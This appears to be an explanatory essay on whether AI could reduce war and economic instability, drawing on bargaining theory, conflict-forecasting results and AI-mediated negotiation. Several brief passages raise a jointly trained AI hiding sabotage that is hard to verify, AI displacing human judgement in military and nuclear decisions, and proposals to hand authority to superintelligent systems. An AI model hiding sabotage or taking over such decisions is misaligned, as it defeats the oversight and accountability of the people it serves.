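# Could AI reduce war and economic instability, and what would have to be true?

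## The claim, and why wars and economic crises happen

Artificial intelligence (AI) might make wars rarer and economies steadier. The argument usually starts from an idea in political science and economics that many wars and economic crises leave nearly everyone involved worse off, but happen anyway because the parties lack information, cannot trust one another's promises or face the wrong incentives. AI could in principle remove some of these causes by improving forecasts, helping rivals reach agreements or detecting when someone breaks one. It could also make these causes worse, because armies and speculators can use it too.

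### Two forms of the claim and four roles for AI

The weak form of the claim is that AI tools help people avoid some wars and economic crises, but people still make the decisions. In *How artificial intelligence can support peace*, a paper from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Hegre suggests using AI to improve the information behind decisions, analyse risks and work through scenarios. *How AI Is Changing War and Peace* (Williams, 2026) lists more specific uses, including forecasting crises, helping with consultations during peace negotiations and monitoring ceasefires.

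The strong form of the claim is that AI systems could largely manage security or the economy themselves, as the machines do in Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict". *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong that its author labels speculative, gives a modern version. It argues that states keep armies because no one can enforce a promise to disarm. Sufficiently capable AI systems could negotiate a settlement between rival powers and then hold the weapons needed to punish anyone who broke it. The author admits that a jointly trained AI could carry hidden sabotage, and that every method of checking for it would also need to be checked. The author guesses that strong enough systems would overcome these problems, because a deal needs only enough verification to be better than the alternative.

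In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, speculates that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or beat the growth of about 10% a year that several East Asian economies achieved late in the twentieth century. This is a claim about growth, and a fast-growing economy can still swing sharply. He also doubts that governments will or should hand economic policy over to an AI. He is even more guarded about war, and sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to inherently favour peace, because it can help either side in a conflict.

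AI might do several quite different jobs, from forecasting to commanding armies, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

- An **adviser** supplies forecasts, analysis or options to someone who then decides. It might warn a foreign ministry of a coming conflict, or a central bank of a recession.
- A **go-between** carries proposals between parties, drafts terms, or holds what each side tells it in confidence. The parties might be two governments, or a bankrupt state and its creditors.
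- An **inspector** checks whether the parties keep an agreement or a rule, such as a ceasefire or a bank's capital requirement.
- A **decision-maker** acts without a person choosing each move, whether the move is a missile launch or a change in interest rates.

The weak claim needs only the adviser, the go-between and the inspector. But an adviser effectively becomes a decision-maker when its users have no time to check its output, or when they fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) reports that Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI was taking over from human judgment in military affairs, including the nuclear domain.

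Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, rejected that description of his own views. He replied that AI must answer to "legitimate democratic processes", and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving those up, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

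### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, and both know this beforehand. They could instead agree on roughly the outcome that fighting would produce and share what it would have destroyed. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that any explanation of war between rational states must therefore show why the two sides failed to find a settlement that both preferred. It is not enough to point out that no world government stops states from attacking, or that an attacker expects to gain more than it loses.

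In his model, two states, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*. Fighting costs A *c*<sub>A</sub> and B *c*<sub>B</sub>, both measured as shares of the prize, so war is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. A prefers a settlement to war if its share is above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B prefers one if A's share is below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The settlements between those two numbers, which both sides prefer to fighting, make up the bargaining range. Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

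Suppose A would win with probability 0.6, and war would cost A 0.10 and B 0.15. War is worth 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 to A and 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B. Any settlement that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75 is therefore better than war for both. If they settle on 0.60, each gains the cost it avoids, 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B.

Making A stronger does not close the range. With a 0.9 chance of winning, A would demand at least 0.80, and B would concede up to the whole prize. An imbalance of power changes how much each side gets but does not by itself give either side a reason to fight. The losses from fighting matter more, and each state weighs them against the value it places on the prize. A state that cares intensely about the prize gives the same number of deaths less relative weight, so the range narrows.

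The result needs three assumptions. Leaders must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. They must not enjoy gambling with their country's survival. And the prize must be divisible.

### What stops rivals from settling

Fearon's main explanations for war are private information and commitment problems. Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other side doesn't, and the side that has it often has a reason to misstate it.

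War can result when A does not know how costly a fight would be for B. Suppose B's cost may be 0.15, as before, or only 0.05. A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. A demand of 0.65 is safe, because B would (just) accept it even at the lower cost. A demand of 0.75 gets A more if B's cost is high but leads to war if it is low. If A puts the chance of the high cost at 70%, the higher demand is worth 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.675. That is more than 0.65, so a rational A runs a 30% risk of a war that both sides would rather avoid.

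States cannot solve this by talking, because a state that would suffer badly in a war gains by claiming it would not, so its rival learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proved that announcements that carry no penalty for the state making them change neither the rival's demand nor the risk of war, at least so long as the rival does not choose its demands at random. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state has to do something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and doing so can itself start the war.

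Secrets about military strength work in a similar way. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence but could not use it to change the Russians' minds. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

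Whether a mediator, human or machine, can guarantee peace depends on what information is private. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal models, separates private information about the cost of fighting from private information about military strength. If only costs are private, a mediator can propose shares in proportion to strength (0.60 for A in the example), and both sides will accept whatever their costs are. If strength is private, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong state will settle only for a large share, and a weak state would claim to be strong to get the same share unless doing so carried a real risk of war. Even a cleverer mediator would need someone to produce evidence of strength that the other side can check, and that evidence can backfire. In one model in the survey, inspections would reveal that a state is unarmed, removing the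 doubt that had deterred a greedy neighbour from attacking.

In a commitment problem, a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and a reason to break it. This can happen even when neither side is hiding anything. A rival's expected growth can create the problem and lead a state to start a preventive war now rather than face a stronger rival later. A concession can also create the problem if it would make the side receiving it stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the two countries fought a costly war that both wished to avoid.

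An advantage to striking first has the same effect. Suppose that in the model A wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.55 if B does. A will now refrain from attacking only if its share is above 0.55, and B only if A's share is below 0.70, so the range of settlements shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15. With a larger advantage, say 0.75 and 0.45, A needs a share of at least 0.65, but B will attack if A's share is above 0.60. Both sides still prefer some settlements to war, but none is self-enforcing, because at least one side would do better by attacking. This happens whenever the gap between the two probabilities exceeds the two sides' combined costs. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large in practice. He thinks they mostly make other causes of war more dangerous by leaving less room for a settlement.

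Nuclear weapons make this part of the theory urgent. Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. In the model's terms, it holds when a first strike would gain little compared with the harm it would bring on the attacker. Second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, keeps that harm enormous. Anything that helps one side find and destroy the other's forces, or makes the other side believe this has become possible, weakens stability.

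Fearon also accepts that states might fight because they cannot divide what they both want, but he finds this explanation less convincing. States can usually pay each other, link one dispute to another, or take turns. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian war, nobody seems to have proposed that the candidates alternate, but this was due more to custom and domestic politics than to the throne being impossible to share. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Two states could toss a coin for a throne, but the loser could still go to war.

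### Causes outside the rational model

Fearon treats each state as a single rational actor and acknowledges that this leaves out important factors, including leaders who collect the benefits of war while other people bear the costs. Even if A's leader bears none of the costs, the leader has no reason to fight for an expected 0.60 of the prize when B would concede up to 0.75. But if fighting also secures the leader's hold on office, and this is worth 0.20 of the prize to the leader, A will settle for nothing less than 0.80. No settlement would then be acceptable to both sides, even if A had better information about B.

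In *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*, published by the Modern War Institute, University of Chicago economist Christopher Blattman adds unaccountable leaders, ideology and misperception to Fearon's two main causes of war. He finds all five in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, though he gives shifting power a smaller role, as a reason for its timing. Vladimir Putin was not accountable to the people who would die in the war, and his advisers badly underestimated how hard it would be. The Ukrainians refused limits on their sovereignty that neighbouring peoples had accepted. Such values can rule out compromise. Baliga and Sjöström cite research on holy places, where each side may see anything less than complete possession as defeat.

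Misperception may be the most promising of these causes for AI to work on. Fearon argued in an aside that if secrets about military strength were often decisive, leaders in a crisis should take a rival's stubbornness as a sign that the rival is stronger than they thought. He knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way. He concluded that disagreements about strength may owe more to the difficulty of the problem than to secrets, with analysts drawing different conclusions from much the same facts. An AI that reasons better from shared facts could help reduce these disagreements without anyone giving up a secret, provided the leader wants to hear the answer.

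Most rivalries never reach war. Blattman points out that in the fifteen years before 1914, Europe's leaders got through one crisis after another without a general war, despite the same nationalism and capacity for error as in 1914. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, AI could lower the odds of war for decades without anyone being able to name a war it had prevented.

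### Economic instability and its causes

Economic instability means sharp swings in output, employment or prices, and breakdowns of the financial system. Some of it is caused by events outside the economy, such as a pandemic or a failed harvest, and AI could at best improve the response to these. The rest has four main kinds of cause, most of which have a counterpart in the theory of war.

Missing information is the cause that wars and economic crises share most closely. In 2008 banks stopped lending to one another partly because they couldn't tell which others held worthless mortgage securities. A weak bank has reason to look sound, much as a weak state has reason to look strong, so others have little reason to believe its assurances. The mathematics also overlaps. Baliga and Sjöström compare bargaining between states with earlier work on buyers and sellers, who can fail to agree on a price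 that would suit both because each hides what the deal is worth to them.

Coordination failures happen when everyone does something harmful only because they expect others to do it. Depositors run on a healthy bank, and firms cut investment, because they expect others to do the same. The military version is the "Hobbesian trap", in which states that want only security attack for fear of being attacked. Even a small chance that the other side is aggressive can frighten the most nervous governments into striking first. That gives calmer governments reason to fear them and strike first too, which in turn alarms governments that are calmer still. Forecasts are an awkward remedy because a public warning of a bank run can start one.

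Bad incentives can contribute to economic crises, just as they can contribute to wars when leaders profit from fighting. Before 2008, many American lenders sold their mortgages to investors, so they had little reason to check whether borrowers could repay. Governments also have a commitment problem. They may vow never to rescue a reckless bank, but in a crisis a rescue looks cheaper than a collapse, and banks take more risk because they expect to be rescued.

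Policy error contributes to economic crises much as misperception contributes to wars. Between 1929 and 1933 the US Federal Reserve let the country's money supply fall by about a third, which turned a recession into the Great Depression. The comparison with war is limited, however, because the Federal Reserve had the legal power to do better. Inside a country, courts enforce contracts and a central bank can lend to everyone at once, but rival states have no equivalent institutions between them. An adviser with a better forecast may therefore achieve more in a finance ministry than in a dispute between two armies, where often no one can enforce a deal.

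### Six conditions

Six things have to be true for AI to reduce war or economic instability. How much each one matters depends on which of the four roles the AI plays. For instance, both sides must trust an AI inspector for it to be of any use, but a government can take private advice from a system that its rivals distrust.

1. **The instability has a cause that AI can act on.** A better forecast does nothing about a leader who expects to profit from the war.
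2. **The system is reliable under stress and attack.** Crises are rare and unlike ordinary times, and they are when an enemy has most reason to deceive it.
3. **Rivals trust it.** Evidence changes a bargain only if the other side believes it.
4. **Those in charge gain from using it for stability.** Otherwise they will use the same tools to win a war or ride a boom.
5. **Control over it stays accountable.** Whoever commands a system strong enough to enforce peace could also use it to dominate, and the author of *Freeing Thucydides* accepts that a settlement could lock in the bad goals of whoever held power at the time.
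6. **The same abilities do not destabilise more than they stabilise.** Sensors that verify a treaty can also find missiles to destroy, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, another LessWrong essay, argues from Fearon's own two mechanisms that the race to build superintelligent AI could provoke a pre-emptive attack.

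## Better information about strength, resolve and coming conflicts

Better information might prevent wars that start because one side misjudges the other. AI can help analysts search satellite images for troop movements, combine the images with other data and estimate how a conflict will develop. A government could use the results to judge a rival's strength before making it an offer. Outsiders such as the UN could use them to see a war coming and try to stop it.

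### When a better signal prevents war, and when it causes one

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Only A knows whether it is strong or weak. If A is strong, it would win a war with probability 0.7, so war is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to it. If A is weak, it would win with probability 0.4, so war is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. B makes one offer, and A accepts if the offer is at least as good as fighting.

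B can offer 60, which A accepts whether it is strong or weak, and keep 40. If B offers 30 instead, a weak A accepts and B keeps 70, but a strong A fights and B gets 30 − 10 = 20. If B thinks the chance that A is strong is *q*, the low offer gives B an average of 70(1 − *q*) + 20*q* = 70 − 50*q*. This is more than 40 when *q* is below 0.6, so B then makes the low offer and risks war.

Suppose B correctly estimates a 30% chance that A is strong. B offers 30, and war follows 30% of the time. Now suppose B has an AI system that classifies A as strong or weak and is right 90% of the time. A "strong" result raises B's estimate to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%, so B offers 60 and there is no war. A "weak" result lowers the estimate to about 5%, so B offers 30. War now happens only when A is strong and the system classifies it as weak, which is 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of the time.

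If the system is right only 60% of the time, a report of "strong" raises B's estimate to just 39%, so B still makes the low offer and the risk of war stays at 30%. The system has to be right about 78% of the time to have any effect.

The same technology can also create a risk of war where there was none. If B starts out 70% sure that A is strong, it offers 60 and there is peace. With the 90% accurate system, a report of "weak" cuts B's estimate to 21%, and B offers only 30. If the report is wrong, A fights, so war happens 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% of the time. B would still want the system, because its expected payoff rises by 6.7, from 40 to 46.7. A's expected payoff falls by 8.1, and the difference of 1.4 is the expected cost of the extra wars.

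| How often the system is right | Risk of war if B starts at 30% | Risk of war if B starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 30% | 0% |
| 60% | 30% | 0% |
| 65% | 30% | 24.5% |
| 80% | 6% | 14% |
| 90% | 3% | 7% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

When B starts at 70%, the risk is highest with a system barely accurate enough for B to act on, and it falls as accuracy improves further. The effect of a new system therefore depends on how governments would behave without it. It restrains a government that would otherwise have gambled, but it can embolden one that uncertainty had kept cautious.

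### Bluffing, hiding and rival forecasts

A weak A gains 30 if B mistakes it for a strong one, so it may also interfere with the system. In the earlier case, B starts with a 30% belief that A is strong, and the 90% system reports a weak A as strong 10% of the time. If A can use decoys and false data to push that error rate above about 26%, a report of "strong" no longer convinces B enough to change its offer, and the risk of war returns to 30%. This can happen without A's bluffs fooling B, as long as B knows they are common.

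A strong state may have reason to hide its strength, as Japan did in 1904, if revealing its plans would spoil them. Better detection may also lead states to hide more. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a forum post based on a summer research project, cites a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which states that start with no secrets choose to create some, for example by arming unpredictably. The post therefore argues that better prediction is unlikely to do much to prevent war between two great powers. It might do more between a great power and a small one, though it could also make the small one easier to attack.

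Resolve is harder to observe than weapons. Satellite images can show how many tanks a country has, but the number of deaths its government would accept depends partly on future events, and its leaders may not know the answer themselves. Analysts could use AI to look for clues in speeches and budgets. But a government that expects this will choose its words accordingly, and Fearon showed that statements are uninformative when a government can make them just as easily whether or not it is resolved.

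The two sides may also have different forecasts. Suppose A's system gives A a 0.7 chance of winning, while B's system puts A's chance at 0.4. A will not settle for less than 60 and B will not concede more than 50, so they fight. With these costs, no settlement is possible if A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of it by more than 20 percentage points. If both governments believed the same forecast, the gap would close. But *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* warns that governments could run separate national systems and hold on to conflicting evidence, especially if nobody can see how the systems reach their answers.

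Even an accurate forecast can cause a war if only the side it favours believes it. Suppose both sides thought A's chance of winning was 0.5 and would have accepted any settlement that gave A between 40 and 60. A then gets a reliable forecast of 0.9 and demands at least 80. B would concede that much if it believed the forecast, but it will offer no more than 60 if it still believes 0.5. A confident prediction of victory can also remove a reason for restraint, because leaders who dislike gambling may avoid a war when they cannot tell how it would go.

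### Evidence from reconnaissance satellites

Reconnaissance satellites offer a historical test because they greatly increased what states could see of one another. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) argues that they ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) tested whether they also reduced fighting, using data on pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. A pair was significantly less likely to become involved in a military dispute with high casualties if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. In an essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke add that the protective effect for satellite owners remained after they accounted for military power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

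Their explanation is that satellites keep working when everyone knows about them, while a human spy or a hacked computer stops being useful once the target finds out. A state that learns a rival's weakness from a spy or a hack is therefore tempted to exploit it in an attack rather than mention it in a negotiation. With satellites, a would-be attacker knows that others can see its preparations, and an advantage that both sides can see usually leads to concessions instead of war. If this is right, AI that analyses commercial satellite images should be more stabilising than AI that relies on secret access to a rival's networks.

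The finding is a correlation, and statistical significance does not measure how large or important an effect is. States did not acquire satellites at random. The first three to do so, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, also had nuclear weapons, which gave others a strong reason not to attack them. Satellites also helped to monitor arms treaties. It is therefore hard to know how much of the peace came from satellites making surprise attacks more difficult.

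Ukraine is a discouraging case. Writing for Good Authority, a political science site, a few weeks before Russia invaded in February 2022, Gartzke and Early pointed out that Russia could no longer hide its build-up. Without surprise, an invasion would have to be huge, and they thought this "could give Putin pause". American officials used satellite images to rally support. Putin did not deny the build-up but denied that he was preparing to invade, and then he invaded. Gartzke and Early had cautioned that people cannot use satellites to answer the "why" questions about a rival. Putin also could not have learned from pictures of Ukraine's army how hard Ukrainians would fight. After the invasion, Gartzke and Early argued that knowing where Russia was preparing to strike helped Ukraine defend itself, but this knowledge did not prevent the war.

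Attackers can use satellite images too. According to *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, a paper on military uses of space, Iraq was buying them from France when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and France cut off the supply only after the invasion.

### How well conflict forecasting works

Predicting that a war will continue is much easier than predicting that one will begin. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), developed by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, uses machine learning to forecast conflict deaths up to three years ahead. It correctly picked seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023, according to PRIO (2025). But wars tend to persist, so repeating the previous year's list would also get many of them right. All ten countries that VIEWS expected to be the deadliest in 2026 already had armed conflicts.

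The number of deaths is harder to predict. For Ukraine, VIEWS gave a central estimate of 28,300 battle deaths in 2026, less than half of the 59,600 that researchers had already counted in 2025. The estimate allowed for a possible end to the war, and PRIO acknowledges that VIEWS forecasts also tend to be conservative.

A forecasting system is only worth having if it beats a simple rule, and many do not. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. Even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

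This is partly because peace is so common. In the VIEWS data, 87% of country-months have no deaths from armed conflict, so the best single guess for a peaceful country is almost always zero, which is useless as a warning. Hegre and colleagues therefore designed a new competition in which 13 teams had to give the probabilities of different death tolls. They compare a forecast of a 60% chance of one death with a forecast of a 1% chance of 120 deaths. The expected death tolls are only 0.6 and 1.2, so both forecasts would look harmless as single figures, but the second should worry a government trying to prevent a disaster.

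The teams made their forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before the period began. One of the benchmarks they had to beat, Conflictology, is based on the assumption that the coming months will resemble the past twelve. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), a paper on one of the competing models, describes the local version, which treats an area's monthly death tolls from the previous year as the likely tolls for each month ahead. PRIO reported that this benchmark was ahead of every team's model at both the national and the local level in February 2025, more than halfway through the competition.

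Conflictology cannot predict an outbreak in a place that has been peaceful all year. Some of the competing models have the same limitation. In the preprint of the competition paper, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) describe one as unable "by construction" to predict the outbreak of conflicts. Such models can still score well because most places stay as they are. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model best predicts new outbreaks, the task that matters most for prevention.

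The Conflict Alert System from ACLED, an organisation that collects data on political violence, forecasts events such as battles and attacks on civilians rather than deaths. It covers every country and its provinces for the next six four-week periods. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, new forecasts are published each week with accuracy figures for earlier ones. ACLED (2025) forecast 13,971 events worldwide for January 2025. A global total can be nearly right even if the country forecasts are badly wrong, because overestimates in some places cancel underestimates in others. Someone trying to prevent a particular war needs to know how accurate the system was in that country, and whether it did better than repeating last month's count.

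Language models could in principle predict outbreaks of war better, because they can read about political events that leave no trace in past death tolls. But most published tests of their conflict forecasts cover wars already under way. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tests whether they can predict if deaths over the next 14 days will rise more than 30% above a two-week baseline. The 310 main test cases come from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. Deaths rose by that much in 21% of them, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 79% of the time without ever giving a warning.

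*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested two models released in 2024, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, on 660 cases. In one part of the test, the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. In seven countries that the paper classes as under-covered, including Somalia and Yemen, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases and so caught all 53 escalations. GPT-4o caught 60% of them, but only 22% of its escalation predictions were right, slightly worse than the 25% expected from picking cases at random. In eight other countries, GPT-4o missed every escalation, including all 11 in Ethiopia. Both models are now old, and these results don't show what current models can do with up-to-date evidence.

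On more general questions, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared language models with people on Metaculus, a forecasting site. It used Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the probability given and what happens, so lower is better. The best models appeared to beat the ordinary human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. Models have improved a great deal since that comparison in July 2025. Even a model that outperformed the experts on general questions would still need to be tested on outbreaks of war, where there are few past cases to learn from.

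The rarity of outbreaks also means that even a good system will produce many false alarms. Suppose a system watches 1,000 peaceful countries for a year, and war breaks out in 10 of them. If it catches 90% of the outbreaks and wrongly raises the alarm for 10% of the other countries, it will give 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones, so only one warning in twelve will be right.

### Why warnings often bring no action

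A one-in-twelve chance of war could easily justify a small step such as sending an envoy, although a minister who has seen eleven false alarms for every real one has some excuse for waiting. Sending troops or cutting off trade is harder to justify because the drawbacks are certain and immediate. If these measures prevent a war, the government will have nothing else to show for them, and the forecast will look like another false alarm.

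Many warnings also come too late. *Warning Without Response*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, says that early-warning systems often activate only when a crisis is imminent and de-escalation is the only option left. They are better at detecting protests and violence than underlying causes such as rising food prices or falling trust in the state. AI might help detect those causes. But the report also attributes the problem to limited political will, and a more accurate forecast does not give a government a reason to care about a war in another country. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows that even a correct warning and a threat of severe sanctions may not prevent a war.

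Hardly anyone knows how much difference the forecasts make. PRIO says in *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), its annual report on a VIEWS project, that the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for internal planning, but that it is "rarely made privy" to how. It has no way to find out what decisions organisations make because of them. Hegre and colleagues think it more realistic to expect forecasts to help people deal with the consequences of an escalation than to help prevent it.

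One remedy is to agree on the response and set aside the money beforehand. PRIO is working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on a procedure that would feed VIEWS forecasts into decisions automatically, so that funding arrives before a conflict causes a food crisis. *The long road to acting ahead*, a review of such schemes, cites evidence that acting early can improve food security and protect livelihoods, though it finds that the schemes struggle in places affected by conflict. Preventing war itself would be much harder to automate. An aid agency can buy grain when a forecast crosses a threshold, but a government will not want a computer to decide when it threatens sanctions or sends peacekeepers. The warring parties would also have reason to manipulate the data.

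Better information can prevent wars only if the forecasts are reliable, rivals believe the same evidence and leaders gain from acting on it. As of December 2026, AI is useful for tracking armies and wars already under way, but there is little evidence that it can reliably predict when wars will start. Rivals often don't trust the same evidence, and leaders are often unwilling to act on it. The Center on International Cooperation's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace* reports that the gap between warning and action was still a main subject when researchers and officials met in Stockholm in June 2026.

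## AI as negotiator and mediator

Even governments with good information have to find terms that each will accept. Diplomats do this slowly, and each side usually hides what the other most wants to know. AI might help by bargaining for each side, or by acting as a mediator that both can talk to in confidence.

### How an AI-mediated negotiation would work

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, sets out one design. Each side has its own AI delegate, and a separate neutral system mediates between them. Applied to two governments, it would work roughly like this:

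1. Each government gives its delegate the relevant documents. The delegate asks about anything they leave unclear, such as how much money would make up for losing a port.
2. The delegate chooses a bargaining strategy. It goes back to the government when a decision is important and it is unsure what the government would want.
3. The mediator talks to both delegates, or to the governments themselves. It can use what one side tells it without passing it on to the other.
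4. The mediator searches for deals that both sides would like and proposes them.
5. Each delegate takes the proposal to its government and explains the trade-offs and how hard it would be to get more. The government then decides.

A government could also do more of the negotiating itself. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three with different kinds of AI help. An adviser recommended moves, a coach gave feedback, and a delegate bargained for the player.

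According to Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), negotiators often miss the best deals when time is short, many parties are involved or they cannot share information openly. AI could ease all three problems. For example, a peace treaty that must settle ten issues, each with three possible outcomes, could take 59,049 forms. Diplomats will discuss only a few of these, but a computer can check them all against what each side wants.

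Confidentiality matters because good deals often depend on facts that neither side wants to admit. Suppose two countries dispute a port and a river. The first values the port at 70 and the river at 30, and the second values them the other way round. Each gets 50 if they share both equally, but 70 if the first takes the port and the second takes the river. However, a country that admits it cares little about the river can no longer demand much for giving it up. A mediator that hears both sides privately could propose the swap without either country having to admit its priorities first.

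Delegates would also help when thousands of people need to contribute to a decision. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives, notes that an AI mediator can already combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion changes. A delegate could do much of this for them.

AI mediation does not make governments keep their promises, make leaders who benefit from war want peace, or stop the two sides from lying to the mediator. Forethought accepts that a side will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, and hopes to make such occasions rare or hard for either side to recognise.

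### Why even a perfect mediator misses some deals

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller who owns an object and a buyer who might want it. Each knows privately what the object is worth to them, and neither can be sure that the buyer values it more. The paper proves that no bargaining procedure can find every worthwhile deal if both sides take part voluntarily and no outsider adds money.

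In the standard example, the buyer's value and the seller's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A mediator asks both for their values, approves the sale if the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between them. If the seller is honest, a buyer with a value of 0.8 gains 0.16 on average by telling the truth, but 0.21 by claiming a value of 0.6. Lying loses the buyer a few deals but lowers the price in all the others. The seller has a similar reason to exaggerate.

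Once both sides allow for this, a buyer with a value of 0.8 offers about 0.62, and a seller with a value of 0.6 asks for 0.65. The sale falls through, although any price between 0.6 and 0.8 would have left both better off. In general, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average without a subsidy.

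| Procedure | Smallest gap at which they trade | Worthwhile deals made | Possible gains captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal, with a subsidy | Any | 100% | 100% |
| Best possible without a subsidy | 1/4 | 56% | 84% |
| Broker that maximises its own profit | 1/2 | 25% | 50% |

The best unsubsidised procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile deals but only about 16% of the gains, because the deals it misses are the least valuable ones. Making those deals happen would take an average subsidy of at least 1/6, which equals the average value of all the deals together. The last row shows why it matters who runs the mediator, since a company that maximised its profit would block half of the gains.

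Even a perfect AI mediator would face the same limit. In this example, it could not do better than two people who each name a price and split the difference. To improve on that, it would need something like money from a rich ally or a way to check what the parties tell it. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can also reach every worthwhile deal if they dislike risk enough. The losses from missed deals shrink towards zero as more buyers and sellers join the market (*18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*), but most wars have only two main sides.

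The theorem applies most directly to bargains that may not be worth making, such as paying a rival to close a military base. Avoiding a war is different because both sides know that some settlement would be better than war. Private information about strength, not about the costs of fighting, is what makes a mediator's job hard in that case.

### Keeping a strong side guessing

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) examines what a mediator can achieve when neither side knows the other's strength. The mediator knows only what the parties say and cannot enforce anything, but it can reduce the risk of war by controlling what each side learns about the other.

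For example, suppose two states dispute a prize of size 1, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. War destroys 0.3 of the prize. A strong state takes the remaining 0.7 from a weak one, while two equally matched states get an average of 0.35 each. The mediator asks each state in private how strong it is, and then follows these rules:

- If both say they are weak, it proposes an equal split.
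- If one says it is strong and the other weak, it offers the strong state 0.7 in 62.5% of cases and an equal split in the rest.
- If both say they are strong, it proposes an equal split half the time. Otherwise it walks away, and they fight.

The mediator sometimes walks away, which stops weak states from pretending to be strong, because a weak state that did so might have to fight a strong one. The mediator also occasionally proposes an equal split between unequal states, so a strong state that receives this offer cannot tell whether its rival is weak and does no better by fighting. If everyone follows the rules, war happens only when both states are strong and the mediator walks away, which is 12.5% of the time. If the mediator always gave a strong state a 0.7 share against a weak one, an equal split would reveal to a strong state that its rival was strong too. The mediator would then have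 to walk away more often to deter weak states from lying, and the risk of war would be 20%.

An AI might follow such rules more dependably than a person, who would be tempted to keep trying for peace instead of walking away. But governments might not want a mediator that they know will sometimes let a war begin, or one designed to keep them from learning that their rival is weak.

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested this theory with a computer as the mediator. Pairs of people bargained over a resource, and everyone knew the rules the computer would follow. They were more honest with the computer than people in another group were with each other, and in particular more willing to admit weakness. But they did not reach peace more often.

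The procedure was fragile. If even a few weak players lie, a strong player who receives an equal offer has reason to reject it. Players also lost little by making such mistakes, and two thirds of the weak players did no more than 5% worse than they could have. But many small departures from the ideal strategy together caused much more conflict. An AI mediator that is optimal in theory may therefore fail with real governments, which also make mistakes and do not always trust each other to follow the plan.

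### Experiments with AI mediators

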